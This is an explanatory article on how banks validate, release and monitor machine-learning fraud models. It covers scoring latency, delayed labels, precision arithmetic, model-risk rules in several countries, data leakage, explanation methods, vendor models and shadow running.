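# How banks validate, release and monitor machine-learning fraud models

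## How a bank's fraud model works and how it can fail

A fraud model is a program that estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent while the payment is still under way. Banks have used machine learning for this since the 1990s. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the program's logic, adjusting it on past payments until it separates the ones that turned out to be fraud from the rest as well as it can. The main target is unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal pays with somebody else's card or account. In the UK, banks stopped £1.68 billion of it in 2025 and criminals stole £703.4 million, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking trade body.

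A fraud model that acts on millions of payments a day can do harm on that scale. Banks therefore have procedures for checking a model before use (validation), putting a new version into service (release) and watching it afterwards (monitoring). Which of these deserves the most effort depends on how the model works and how it can fail.

### From request to decision

When a customer pays by card online, the shop's payment company sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, and the bank has to answer while the customer waits. The fraud check gets a small part of that time. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022), a study with the payment processor Worldline, puts it at 100 milliseconds. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit of 250 milliseconds at Ant International,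 which runs payments for digital wallets and merchants. Fetching the customer's history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds of that, and the model may use up to 120.

The request gives little more than the amount, type of shop, country and time. These don't show whether a £90 coat is an unusual purchase for the card, so the bank's systems compute further inputs from the card's past payments, such as how much it has spent in the same country over the last 24 hours. Nguyen and colleagues added 13 such inputs to their original 30 and tested a random forest, a method that averages the answers of many decision trees. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks fraud above genuine payments (higher is better), rose from 0.163 to 0.219.

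The model uses the inputs to compute a fraud score, a number that expresses how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The bank decides what to do by comparing the score with a threshold, the level above which it acts. Most banks have more than one threshold. Deng (2026) explains in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that a bank usually lets a payment with a low score pass, blocks one with a high score, and has a person review one with a score in between.

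Written rules work alongside the model's score. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe this arrangement in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, drawing on their work at the travel site Booking.com. Investigators who spot a new kind of attack can write a rule to catch it until the model learns to detect it.

If the coat payment falls in the middle band, the bank holds it and raises an alert. In the retail-bank process described in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020), most alerts go to the customer's phone first. If the customer does not answer, or the payment does not qualify for an automatic message, a fraud specialist reviews the account's history and may call the customer. When there are more alerts than the specialists can handle, the bank drops the surplus or puts it in a backlog. In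 busy periods, the dropped alerts can amount to well over 30% of the team's capacity.

Banks keep looking for fraud after a payment has cleared. Nguyen and colleagues write that banks tune the instant check to avoid blocking genuine customers, so a large part of the fraud gets through. In a slower second stage, banks use richer data and human investigators to find the remaining fraud and block the cards involved.

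### Finding out what a payment really was

A payment's label records whether it was fraudulent or genuine. A bank needs labels to train its next model and to evaluate its current one. Some labels come from the bank's own investigators. Others come from outside the bank, typically from cardholders who notice a strange payment and dispute it, which starts a chargeback, the process that takes the money back from the merchant. Genuine payments are rarely confirmed, so the bank treats a payment as genuine once enough time has passed without a complaint.

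Confirming the outcome of a payment can take months. Han and colleagues tabulated the label delay, the time between a payment and its confirmed outcome, for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the fraud reports that had reached Ant International by late October, about 66% had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 86% within 60, 94% within 90 and 98% within 120. The count excludes reports that arrived after late October, so the true delay is probably a little longer.

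Nguyen and colleagues report much shorter times, but these measure how soon a defrauded card is blocked after the first fraud, which is within a day for 30% of cards and within a week to ten days for most. Fraud that no alert picked up comes to light only when the cardholder reports it, sometimes weeks later. Scams in which a criminal persuades the customer to send the money can take longest to come to light, and UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes need years to realise what happened. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the interval between decision and outcome the "blind period", because nobody can measure the model's performance directly while it lasts.

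A bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. No money moves, so there is nothing to dispute and no chargeback. If the customer replies to a message confirming that they made the payment, the bank can label it genuine. Otherwise it has only its own suspicion, which Tax and colleagues argue cannot count as a label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes bad models look better than they are, because a model that blocks many genuine customers also prevents the bank from getting much of the evidence that they were genuine.

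One remedy is to let a random share of payments through whatever their score. Tax and colleagues point out that this lets through fraud the bank could have stopped. Ant International did something similar for eight weeks in the summer of 2026. It scored the payments of one business without acting on the scores, so that it could later measure how much of the fraud each of three rival models had ranked near the top.

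### An example bank

An example with illustrative figures shows why these models are hard to judge. Suppose a bank handles 10 million card payments a day, of which 0.05% are fraudulent. Its model flags 70% of the fraudulent payments (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine ones (its false positive rate).

| Payments per day | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,500 | 49,975 | 53,475 |
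| Not flagged | 1,500 | 9,945,025 | 9,946,525 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

The model catches 3,500 frauds and misses 1,500. A false positive rate of half a per cent sounds tiny, but it applies to almost 10 million genuine payments and so produces about 50,000 wrong flags a day. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are in fact fraudulent, is 3,500 divided by 53,475, or about 6.5%. Roughly one flag in fifteen is right. That is mostly a consequence of how rare fraud is, as the general formula makes clear:

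precision = (fraud share × recall) ÷ (fraud share × recall + genuine share × false positive rate)

When the fraud share is 0.0005, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false positive rate is tiny. Such a low fraud share also makes accuracy a useless measure, because a model that flagged nothing would classify 99.95% of payments correctly, compared with 99.5% for the example model.

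Raising recall by one percentage point stops 50 more frauds a day, while cutting the false positive rate by a tenth of a point spares 10,000 genuine payments a day from being flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the bank can't improve one without worsening the other until it has a better model. The number of flags also explains why banks send alerts to phones. If a specialist spent five minutes on each of the 53,475 flagged payments, the bank would need about 600 people working full shifts every day.

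The example's fraud share is realistic for cards but would be far too high for payments in general. UK Finance puts fraud losses at 0.057% of card spending in 2025, though that is a share of value and the example's is a share of the number of payments. Across all types of payment in the European Economic Area, fraud was around 0.002% of value in 2024, according to the EU's banking regulator (EBA, 2025).

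The 70% recall is more doubtful and makes the example somewhat optimistic. It resembles the UK industry's claim to have stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, but that figure is again by value, and it covers all the banks' controls, not one model. In Ant International's live test, each model picked out the riskiest 0.5% of payments, close to the share that the example bank flags. Recall was 7% for the company's older model, 17% for a second and 30% for the newest. Fraud was hard to detect in that business because about three-quarters of its payments came with no customer history. Still, if the example bank's recall were 30% with the same number of false positives, it would miss 3,500 frauds a day and its precision would fall to 2.9%.

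### Four kinds of failure

Fraudsters change their methods, so a model misses more fraud as its training data ages. Tax and colleagues explain that when a system blocks an attack, the attacker alters it and retries until a version works, then uses that version more. According to UK Finance, the average cost of a fraud committed online, by phone or by post with stolen card details fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million. A model that relied heavily on large amounts as a warning sign would have become much less useful over that period.

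This kind of decay is hard to notice. If the example bank's recall fell from 70% to 60%, the model would miss another 500 frauds a day without triggering an error message, and after a month about a third of the fraud reports would still not have arrived. Such change is called drift, and some forms of it don't show up in the model's inputs.

A sound model can also fail because it receives bad data. If a software update breaks the feed that counts a card's payments over the last 24 hours, the count may arrive as zero for every card. A stolen card that is being used repeatedly then looks as if it has made no recent payments. The model itself has not changed, and retraining it would not help while the feed is broken. Problems like this tend to start at a specific moment, often when new code is released, even if the code is correct. Tax and colleagues give the example of a better fraud check at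 login, which stops some criminals earlier and so changes the mix of payments that reaches the payment model.

A bank's response to a score can cause harm even when the score is as accurate as ever. If the example bank sent a text message for each of its 50,000 wrong flags, the customers might each spend a few seconds answering. If it froze their whole accounts instead, some of them could not pay their rent until somebody reviewed the case. Recall, false positive rate and precision would be the same either way. Shen and Kurshan point out that setting the threshold too low for the available staff irritates customers and also gives specialists so many alerts that they fail to reach the ones about real fraud.

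Payments can also go unchecked. The example bank handles about 417,000 payments an hour, of which about 200 are fraudulent. If the model goes down for an hour, the bank can let every payment through unscreened, refuse them all, or switch to a fallback, a simpler rule or process kept ready for outages. A score that arrives after the time limit is as useless as no score. Payments can bypass a working model too, for instance through a new payment channel that nobody connected to it. Wrongly frozen accounts, unscreened payments and outages are all operational failures, meaning harm from a faulty process or system, and they can happen even when the model is excellent.

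These kinds of failure can look alike, and fixing one can cause another. To someone who watches only fraud losses, a dead data feed looks like model decay. Fixing decay means releasing a new model, and that release can break a feed.

### What European banks reported in 2025

Banks publish little about the fraud models they run. A useful recent source is a series of workshops that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held with 13 banks from nine countries between May and August 2025. Ten of the 13 used AI for fraud detection. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) sets out what the banks reported about themselves, without naming them or giving a supervisory assessment. The accompanying newsletter article, *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), warns against generalising from so small a sample.

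The banks described using established methods such as gradient boosting, along with some neural networks, and none used generative AI to detect fraud. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the payment, such as whether the amount exceeds £200. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model combines their outputs into a score.

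Most of the banks had built their models in-house. None let a model keep learning after deployment, because they wanted it to stay stable and auditable. A deployed model therefore stays unchanged until the bank releases a new one, even as fraud patterns change.

Few of the banks had explicit fallback procedures for when the AI fails, and few had automated validation tools. They relied instead on the general controls they apply to all their models. This is probably the most trustworthy finding of the exercise, because a bank has little reason to invent a weakness in front of its supervisor. The reported benefits, higher accuracy and fewer false positives, deserve more caution, and Singh and colleagues add that banks had trouble estimating their financial value. All the banks said they keep people involved. For some that meant a person making the final decision, and for others only a check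 afterwards, for example when a client complains.

Ant International has replaced a gradient-boosting system with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. In a randomised comparison between June and October 2026, Han and colleagues found that the new model had 37.7% lower chargebacks as a share of payment value. By February 2026, the ECB was running workshops on how banks use generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026).

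A bank with a frozen model, changing fraud and no fallback has to decide where its main control should lie, and there are four views on this. The most traditional is that the bank should first prove the model with tests on past payments and a review by people who did not build it. Those who doubt that past payments can settle the question prefer to test the model live in stages, first scoring real payments without acting on the scores (shadow running) and then letting the model decide for a small share of payments (canary release). Others see delay as the greater danger, because fraud can change while a new model awaits approval, and want the bank to update its model fast. The fourth view is that no model will always be right, so the bank should above all control what it does to customers because of a score, since freezing an account can leave a customer unable to pay rent.

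## The view that a model should be proved before it is used

The people who build a model are badly placed to find its faults. They choose the data, the inputs and the tests, so a mistaken assumption in the model is probably in the tests as well. In an interview on the website of RBC Borealis, the AI research arm of Royal Bank of Canada, a practitioner says that people find it very hard to see their own biases, and that a developer may need "a second set of eyes" to catch problems before launch. Those who hold this view want independent validation, in which qualified people who did not build the model check it before it is used to decide any payment.

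They also argue that a fault found before launch harms nobody. Suppose a coding error doubles the example bank's false positive rate. If a validator finds the error before launch, the bank loses a few days of work. If nobody finds it, the bank wrongly flags an extra 50,000 genuine payments every day. The error is hard to see, because a report that only counts blocked payments does not separate genuine customers from criminals.

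### From SR 11-7 to the current rules

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, turned this reasoning into guidance, issued with a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines model risk as the possible harm from decisions based on models that are incorrect or misused. Applying a sound fraud model to the wrong kind of payment therefore counts as a model failure too.

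The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on incentives, competence and influence. At the example bank, a validator whose bonus depends on the launch date lacks the incentive, one who has never worked with chargeback data lacks the competence, and one whose report goes to a manager who can ignore it lacks the influence. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017. The full text of the guidance, the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), suggests judging influence by whether the bank has changed models because of what validators found. The supervisors also warned that managers who use a model rarely challenge results that favour them.

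Under SR 11-7, validators had to evaluate a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design made sense and the evidence supported it. They also had to compare its outputs with what happened (outcomes analysis) and keep monitoring the model in use. If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was to use the model only under tight constraints or not at all. The supervisors based this guidance on their own experience and the industry's, and gave no figures on how many failures validation had prevented.

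The three agencies withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and replaced it with the Federal Reserve's looser *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026) later confirmed in a framework for its examiners that the new principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, a group that includes typical fraud models.

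Other countries have moved towards firmer expectations. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) did so in *Guideline E-23* (2025). The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its guidelines in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

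| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who they cover | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US) | Withdrawn 17 April 2026 | Banks under the Federal Reserve and OCC; from 2017 also FDIC-supervised banks, mainly those with $1 billion or more in assets | All quantitative models |
| SS1/23 (UK) | In force since 17 May 2024 | UK banks, building societies and designated investment firms with permission to calculate their capital using their own models | All models, including bought-in ones |
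| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Final since September 2025, in force from 1 May 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and branches of foreign banks | All models, including machine learning, with lighter duties where the risk is negligible |
| AI risk guidelines (Singapore) | Issued 7 October 2026, in force from 7 October 2027, with phasing | All financial institutions | All AI technologies |

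A UK bank must apply the principles in SS1/23 to its fraud models only if it has permission to use internal models to calculate its capital. A smaller bank without that permission need not follow them for the same fraud model, although the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) invites it to. An amendment in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) made clear that a bank does not have to meet SS1/23 to get the permission. A newly permitted firm has 12 months to comply.

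Canada's guideline extends a 2017 version written for deposit-takers. Singapore's is the only one of the four specifically about AI, and it isn't finished. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the authority plans to consult in 2027 on extra guidance for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on their own.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, largely does not regulate fraud detection. Its heaviest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses. The list includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, but that entry expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud. An ordinary payment fraud model is therefore not subject to the Act's high-risk requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight. A bank that reused its fraud score to decide who gets a loan could not rely on the exception. For euro-area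 banks, the pressure to validate fraud models comes more from banking supervision than from the Act.

### Validating a gradient-boosted fraud model

Suppose the example bank wants to replace its fraud model with a new gradient-boosted one. The rules contain no fixed list of tests, but a validator who followed their principles would do roughly the following.

The developers first write down which payments the model will score and what the bank will do with the scores, and the bank rates the model's risk. Under E-23, the rating accounts for the size of the portfolio, the model's complexity and autonomy, the reliability of its inputs and its effect on customers. A model that can block any of 10 million payments a day without human approval belongs in the top category. The rating determines how thoroughly validators review the model, how often they repeat the review and how senior the person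 who approves the model must be.

The validator then checks the data, which OSFI expects to be accurate, representative, traceable and timely. A fraud model's data can fall short of each of these standards. If labels were delayed as long as Ant International's, about a third of the frauds in month-old payments would still be labelled "genuine", and a model trained on those payments would learn to let similar ones through. The validator also asks how the developers treated payments that the old model blocked, which often have no reliable label.

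A second check of a model is most useful for finding data leakage, where the training data contain information that did not yet exist when the bank had to decide on a payment. Suppose a criminal uses a stolen card on 3 March and the cardholder disputes the payment on 20 March. In June the developers build their training table, with the number of disputes on the card as one of the inputs. If they take that number from the current database, the payment of 3 March shows one dispute, which is the one that revealed the fraud. The model learns that a dispute means fraud and performs very well in tests. When it scores a live payment, the dispute has not happened yet, so the count is zero and the model's best input no longer helps it detect the fraud.

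Leakage is dangerous because it makes results look better, and a development team under pressure to deliver has little reason to investigate good results. To find it, a validator can take a sample of payments, rebuild every input using only records timestamped before each payment, and compare the results with the training table. An input that seems to predict fraud almost perfectly also deserves suspicion. Some leaks are subtler. A shop's fraud rate averaged over a whole year includes months after the payment. Splitting payments at random between training and testing can put payments from one criminal's spree in both sets, so that the model only has to recognise the card. Later payments don't exist yet at the instant check, but they are valid evidence in the slower second stage of fraud detection, where Nguyen and colleagues use them deliberately.

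To judge conceptual soundness, the validator asks whether the method and inputs suit the problem. In a gradient-boosting model, a cut-off at £200 in the trees can give a payment of £201 a far higher score than one of £199. The model also treats all amounts above its highest cut-off alike, so £5,000 and £50,000 may get the same score if the training data held few large payments. The FDIC text recommends sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes inputs slightly, then changes several at once, then sets them to extreme values, and watches the output. For a fraud model, it makes sense to also simulate a failed data feed by setting the 24-hour spending count to zero on every card and measuring how much fraud the model then misses. The validator should also ask which inputs a criminal can control, since a criminal can easily buy something at a plausible hour but would find it much harder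 to fake years of ordinary spending on the card.

### Testing it against what happened

The main part of outcomes analysis is an out-of-time test, which uses payments made later than any the model was trained on. Supervisors use the term "back-testing" for comparing forecasts with outcomes from such a period, and the FDIC text states that holding back part of the original data is no substitute. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a discussion with firms, explains that training and test data drawn from one sample share its defects, so the test may not reveal that the sample was unrepresentative.

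Suppose the developers train on payments from January to June and the validator tests on July. At a fixed false positive rate of 0.5%, the model catches 78% of the fraud in a random sample of payments held back from those six months, but only 70% of the fraud in July. The eight-point gap could mean that fraud changed, or that information leaked between the training payments and the random sample. The validator has to find out which before trusting either number.

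The July figure itself is precise overall and vague in its parts. The example bank sees about 155,000 frauds in a month, so chance alone would move a measured recall of 70% by only a quarter of a point either way. For a new type of payment with just 100 frauds in July, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09

so the true recall could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. Frauds also come in sprees by the same criminal, which makes the real uncertainty larger still. A validator who reports only the overall figure could miss a model that fails badly on the bank's newest product.

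Comparing the model with a simpler one shows whether its complexity is worthwhile. Suppose a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is much easier to inspect, catches 64% of July's fraud at the same false positive rate. The gradient-boosted model stops 300 more frauds a day, or about £11 million a year if the average fraud is £100, a gain few banks would turn down. If the gap were only half a percentage point, the gradient-boosted model would stop 25 more frauds a day, and the simpler model might be the better choice. In its slides, the Prudential Regulation Authority says much the same about cases where the gain from machine learning is limited. The validator should also run the bank's current model on the same payments, because a new model that beats a logistic regression may still do worse than the one it is meant to replace.

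### Explaining a single score

A fraud specialist who calls a customer needs to know why the model flagged the payment. Many banks use SHAP, which divides a score among the inputs. It calculates how much each input changes the score, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. For example, a model might have an average score of 2 out of 100 and score a particular payment at 30. Given only the amount, the score would be 6. Given only the country, it would be 10.

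| Order | Change from the amount | Change from the country |
|---|---|---|
| Amount first | 6 − 2 = 4 | 30 − 6 = 24 |
| Country first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Average | 12 | 16 |

The two averages add up to 28, which is the difference between this payment's score and the usual score. The specialist can see that the country mattered somewhat more.

The explanation can mislead even when its arithmetic is tidy. The Prudential Regulation Authority warns that SHAP and similar methods assume that inputs are independent of each other, which they rarely are. Its researchers compared the methods' rankings with the true importance of each input. For some combinations of model and method, an input whose true rank was 35th came out second. Fraud inputs are often correlated. For example, the number of payments on a card in the last 24 hours tends to rise with the amount spent. The test covered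 rankings across a whole model, so it doesn't prove that the reasons given for one payment are wrong. Still, a validator would be unwise to accept a sensible-looking list of reasons as evidence that the model works. A safer check is to change an input, score the payment again and see whether the result moves as the explanation implied.

### From the tested model to the live one

Banks usually test one version of a model and run another. Developers build the first with data-analysis tools, and engineers then rebuild its inputs in a system that must answer within milliseconds. The two versions can differ in small ways. For example, one may count the last 24 hours from the moment of payment and the other from midnight, or one may treat a missing value as blank and the other as zero.

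The bank checks that the two versions of the model match by sending the same payments through both and comparing the scores one by one. Comparing only averages can hide errors, because those in opposite directions cancel out. At 10 million payments a day, a 0.1% difference in decisions would affect 10,000 payments daily. The FDIC text treats this check as part of process verification, which also includes controls that let only approved people change the code and that log every change. Under E-23, banks should also test that the model works as expected in its live environment.

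The validator then proposes limits on the model's use. The bank might approve it for online card payments but not for bank transfers, which were not in its training data. It might allow automatic blocking only above a very high score, and require a text message to the customer below that. OSFI allows a bank to approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them, or if those responsible justify using it anyway. The second condition is lenient, and a bank that relied on it often would have little effective challenge left.

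The rules written by fraud investigators need attention too, because a badly written rule can block as many customers as a bad model. SS1/23 doesn't class simple rules as models, but the Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to consider similar controls where complex rules strongly affect business decisions.

Finally, someone other than the developer decides whether the model may go live. In Canada's scheme, the reviewer reports findings and a recommendation to an approver, often a committee, which makes that decision and confirms the model's risk rating.

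### What the bank writes down

The developers' documentation must allow someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it. OSFI expects it to cover how to set up and run the model, its assumptions and methods, its data sources, the role of expert judgement, the developers' tests and where the model should not be used. The validation report records what the reviewers examined, what they found and what the bank did about it.

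The bank also keeps an inventory of all its models. E-23 has the most detailed list of minimum contents for an inventory, and the table shows those entries for the example bank.

| Inventory fields | Example entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| ID, name, description and version | CF-07, card fraud score, version 4 | Find the model that made the decision |
| Date of deployment | 9 March | See whether the trouble began with the release |
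| Owner, developer, reviewer and approver | Four named people or teams | Check that the reviewer was independent |
| Origin | Built in-house | Know whether to call a vendor |
| Data sources and dependencies | 24-hour spending feed, merchant table | Trace bad scores back to a feed |
| Approved uses | Online card payments | Spot a use that nobody tested |
| Limitations and exceptions | Many wrong flags on cards under 30 days old | See what the bank already knew |
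| Risk rating, last and next review dates | High, February, August | Judge whether the review was deep enough, or late |
| Monitoring status | Normal | Learn whether any check had raised a warning |

Suppose a bank receives many complaints in April from customers whose new cards keep failing. The investigator sees that version 4 of the model went live on 9 March and that the complaints began the next day. The inventory lists a weakness on new cards, and the validation report shows that the approver accepted it on condition that the bank would only text these customers and never block them. Whoever set up the blocking is then at fault. If the report had contained no test on new cards, the validation would have been at fault. If the model had passed such a test, the investigator could run the same test payments through the live system, and different scores would point to a problem in the code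 or a data feed.

To answer a single customer's complaint, the bank needs a log of each payment as well as the inventory. The log should record the inputs as they stood at that moment, the score, the model version, the threshold and the action taken. Rebuilding the inputs later from the current database would bring back the leakage problem, because the database now contains information that wasn't available when the model scored the payment.

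According to its slides, the Prudential Regulation Authority found that some firms' model inventories contradicted the firms' own policies. For example, a policy might say that every machine-learning model has at least medium complexity, while the inventory lists some as low. A model rated too low gets a lighter review than it should, and people who rely on the inventory won't notice the error.

### Models bought from a vendor

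Many banks buy fraud scores from vendors that won't reveal their code or training data, but the banks remain responsible. The SS1/23 principles cover vendor models, and Singapore's guidelines make institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

Under SR 11-7, the bank was to ask the vendor for evidence of how it had designed and tested the product, and for the product's known limitations. If the bank could not see the code, it was to rely on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models, and to check the vendor's scores against its own outcomes. For a fraud model, this means running past payments through the vendor's system and checking which known frauds it ranks highly. The bank should ask for the date of the vendor's newest training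 data and use only later payments, because a vendor that pools data from many banks may already have trained on the earlier ones and their outcomes. Testing on those would measure memorization instead of the ability to detect new fraud.

A vendor can also change its model without the bank noticing. To detect this, the bank can score a fixed set of test payments every week, since any change in the scores would mean that the model has changed. The bank also needs a plan in case the vendor goes out of business or ends the contract, and the FDIC text advises keeping as much knowledge in-house as possible for that reason.

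These tests can show that a bought-in model works on the bank's payments, but not why, so they give little warning of where it will stop working. techUK's *Event roundup* reports that panellists at an industry summit complained that firms must validate whole AI systems without access to the components or training data of the language models inside them. The panellists thought this pushed companies towards traditional machine learning. A gradient-boosted fraud score is easier to examine, because the vendor can list the inputs and the bank can vary them one at a time.

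### Fraud that no past payment contains

The main objection to this approach is that a test on past payments cannot show how well a model will catch new fraud. Criminals adapt to the model in use, so the July test measures the new model against attacks designed to beat the old one. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepted part of this objection, warning that firms often test models on clean, carefully chosen data and then use them in noisy or adversarial conditions, which makes the test results too optimistic.

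Defenders of validation reply that they always meant it to continue after launch. Under SR 11-7 a bank had to review each model at least once a year, validate material changes and track early-warning measures from soon after launch. E-23 lists events that should trigger a new review, including drift, breaches of performance limits and new data sources. Under the FDIC text, a bank that lacked the data to validate a model properly was to record the fact, inform senior management and add other controls. Defenders can also point out that leaked data, mismatched code and untested uses have nothing to do with new kinds of fraud. A careful reviewer can find these problems on past payments, while a bank that skips the review will encounter them after the model is in use.

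That last argument is hard to answer. The promise of continuing validation is less convincing, because a yearly review is far too slow to keep up with fraudsters who adapt in days. The Prudential Regulation Authority has said that even six-monthly checks may be too infrequent for models that recalibrate themselves. Most fraud models don't recalibrate themselves, but the fraud they face keeps changing.

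Waiting for proof also means that the training data is older at launch. In the example, July's outcomes are about 98% complete only at the end of November, when the newest payment in the training data is five months old. If the validator accepted outcomes after 60 days instead of 120, the bank could launch two months sooner, but about 14% of July's frauds would still count as genuine payments in the test.

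## The view that a model should be tested on live payments in stages

Stored payments have cleaner data than live ones. By the time a validator tests a model on July's payments, the late records have arrived and somebody has probably corrected the worst errors. A live payment comes with only the data the bank's systems can fetch in a few dozen milliseconds. *Shipping Rule Changes with Less Guesswork*, part of the manual for ezrules, an open-source program that runs fraud rules, describes how a change that passed its tests can still go wrong soon after release. For example, a number may arrive as text, traffic may peak at an hour that the test period barely covered, or a new product may send payments unlike any in the test.

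Many release engineers, payment companies and digital banks treat live payments as the test that matters most. They start with shadow running, move to a canary release and widen it only while nothing goes wrong. Nugman (2022), in *Ship to Production, Darkly*, reports that engineers replacing a fraud model at the delivery company DoorDash feared the new version might block every transaction, or its database queries might bring the company's systems to a halt. A test on stored payments can't rule out an overload, because it puts no load on the live systems.

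### What stored payments hide

Late data is the least obvious problem. Banks compute slow-moving inputs, such as a customer's spending over the past year, in a batch job that runs perhaps once a night. Suppose the job that adds Monday's payments finishes at 6 a.m. on Tuesday. A payment at 2 a.m. on Tuesday then gets a total that ends on Sunday night. If a developer later builds the training table from the finished records, the same payment will get a total that includes Monday, so the model will learn from fresher data than it gets in use. Engineers call this training-serving skew. Stripe's *Shepherd* describes a model with more than 200 inputs that detects fraud in euro bank payments. To deal with the skew, Stripe's engineers built the delays into the training data.

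Some inputs don't arrive at all. Engineers at Monzo, a British digital bank, explain in *Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform* that they can set a time limit on fetching inputs. When the limit passes, the system sends the model only the inputs it has, so that one slow database doesn't hold up the payment. This is sensible, but the model sometimes has to score a payment with several inputs blank, a combination that may be rare in the training data.

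Average speed can be misleading too. Mora (2024), in *How Adyen does AI*, reports that the payment company's models return a score in 20 milliseconds on average, but the slowest 1% of scores take 100 milliseconds or more. If the example bank had the same figures and a limit of 100 milliseconds, about 100,000 payments a day would not be scored in time.

Testing on synthetic data does not remove the need to test on live payments. Nahimana and Gaba (2026) built the detector in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* on 9.5 million synthetic payments, and they warn that such data can't reproduce missing fields, format changes or late corrections.

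### Who tests this way

Barclays' *Scam Detection models on an internal machine learning platform* (2023), a set of conference slides, lists the bank's steps in order: automated tests, a shadow stage, a go-live decision and monitoring. The shadow stage includes "features maturation", which presumably means giving running totals time to collect enough data. For example, a 90-day average isn't right until the system has collected 90 days of payments.

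At least one bank that favours live testing also accepts the case for validation. Monzo (2021) wrote that formal reviews by internal and external auditors complement technical checks such as shadow running but do not replace them. Six months later, Monzo (2022) reported using shadow running extensively.

Nubank, which serves customers in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia, is harder to classify because it works like a bank for its customers but grew in Brazil under payment and lending licences, without a full banking licence. Nubank says it runs every new fraud rule and model in shadow before full release, on a platform that processes about 450 million events a day. Adyen is a payment company that also holds banking licences in Europe and the US. Stripe processes charges for merchants. Outside the financial industry, Degiorgi gave a talk in March 2026 on running new fraud models in shadow at Swiss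 Post, the postal operator.

These accounts show that staged testing is feasible at very large volumes. They are weaker evidence that it prevents failures, because none reports how many faults each stage caught. Most are also partly advertisements. Monzo's and Nubank's posts, for example, end by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Practices at merchants' payment companies may also not carry over fully to banks, because a wrong decision at Stripe usually loses a merchant a sale, while one at a bank can lock a customer out of an account.

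### Shadow running

Shadow running has five steps:

1. The bank's systems copy each payment request and send the copy to the new model. The current model handles the original as usual.
2. Both models score the payment. The bank acts on the current model's score without waiting for the other one, so customers notice nothing if the new model is slow or crashes.
3. The systems log both scores, along with the inputs each model received, the response times and the action each score would have led to.
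4. Software matches the two records of each payment and picks out the payments on which the models disagree.
5. Fraud specialists and developers review the disagreements, looking for bad inputs as well as bad judgements.

The copy must have no side effects. If the systems behind both models add the payment to the card's 24-hour count, every payment counts twice, and the model protecting customers receives the wrong count. Alerts from the new model must not reach customers' phones.

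DoorDash starts by running the model in shadow on 1% of its traffic or less. Its engineers look for errors, timeouts and missing data, and check that each input has the same value live as in training. They then raise the shadow traffic to 100% to see whether the systems can carry the extra load and to collect enough scores to judge the model. Response time is one of the main things to test at this stage. Nubank's *Practices to Scale Machine Learning Operations* gives a limit of 700 milliseconds for payments on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system.

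A shadow model also needs to receive its copies of payments at the point in the process where it would run in use. To save computing time, Nubank skips a model when a written rule has already marked a payment as high-risk, and filters out low-risk events beforehand. In one case the filter cut a model's load from 2,800 payments a second to 20. A shadow model that received all 2,800 would be tested on a different mix of payments from the one it would handle in use, so its results would be of little help.

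For the example bank, one day in shadow might look like this:

| Payments in one day | New model flags | New model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model flags | 41,000 | 12,475 | 53,475 |
| Current model does not flag | 13,000 | 9,933,525 | 9,946,525 |
| Total | 54,000 | 9,946,000 | 10,000,000 |

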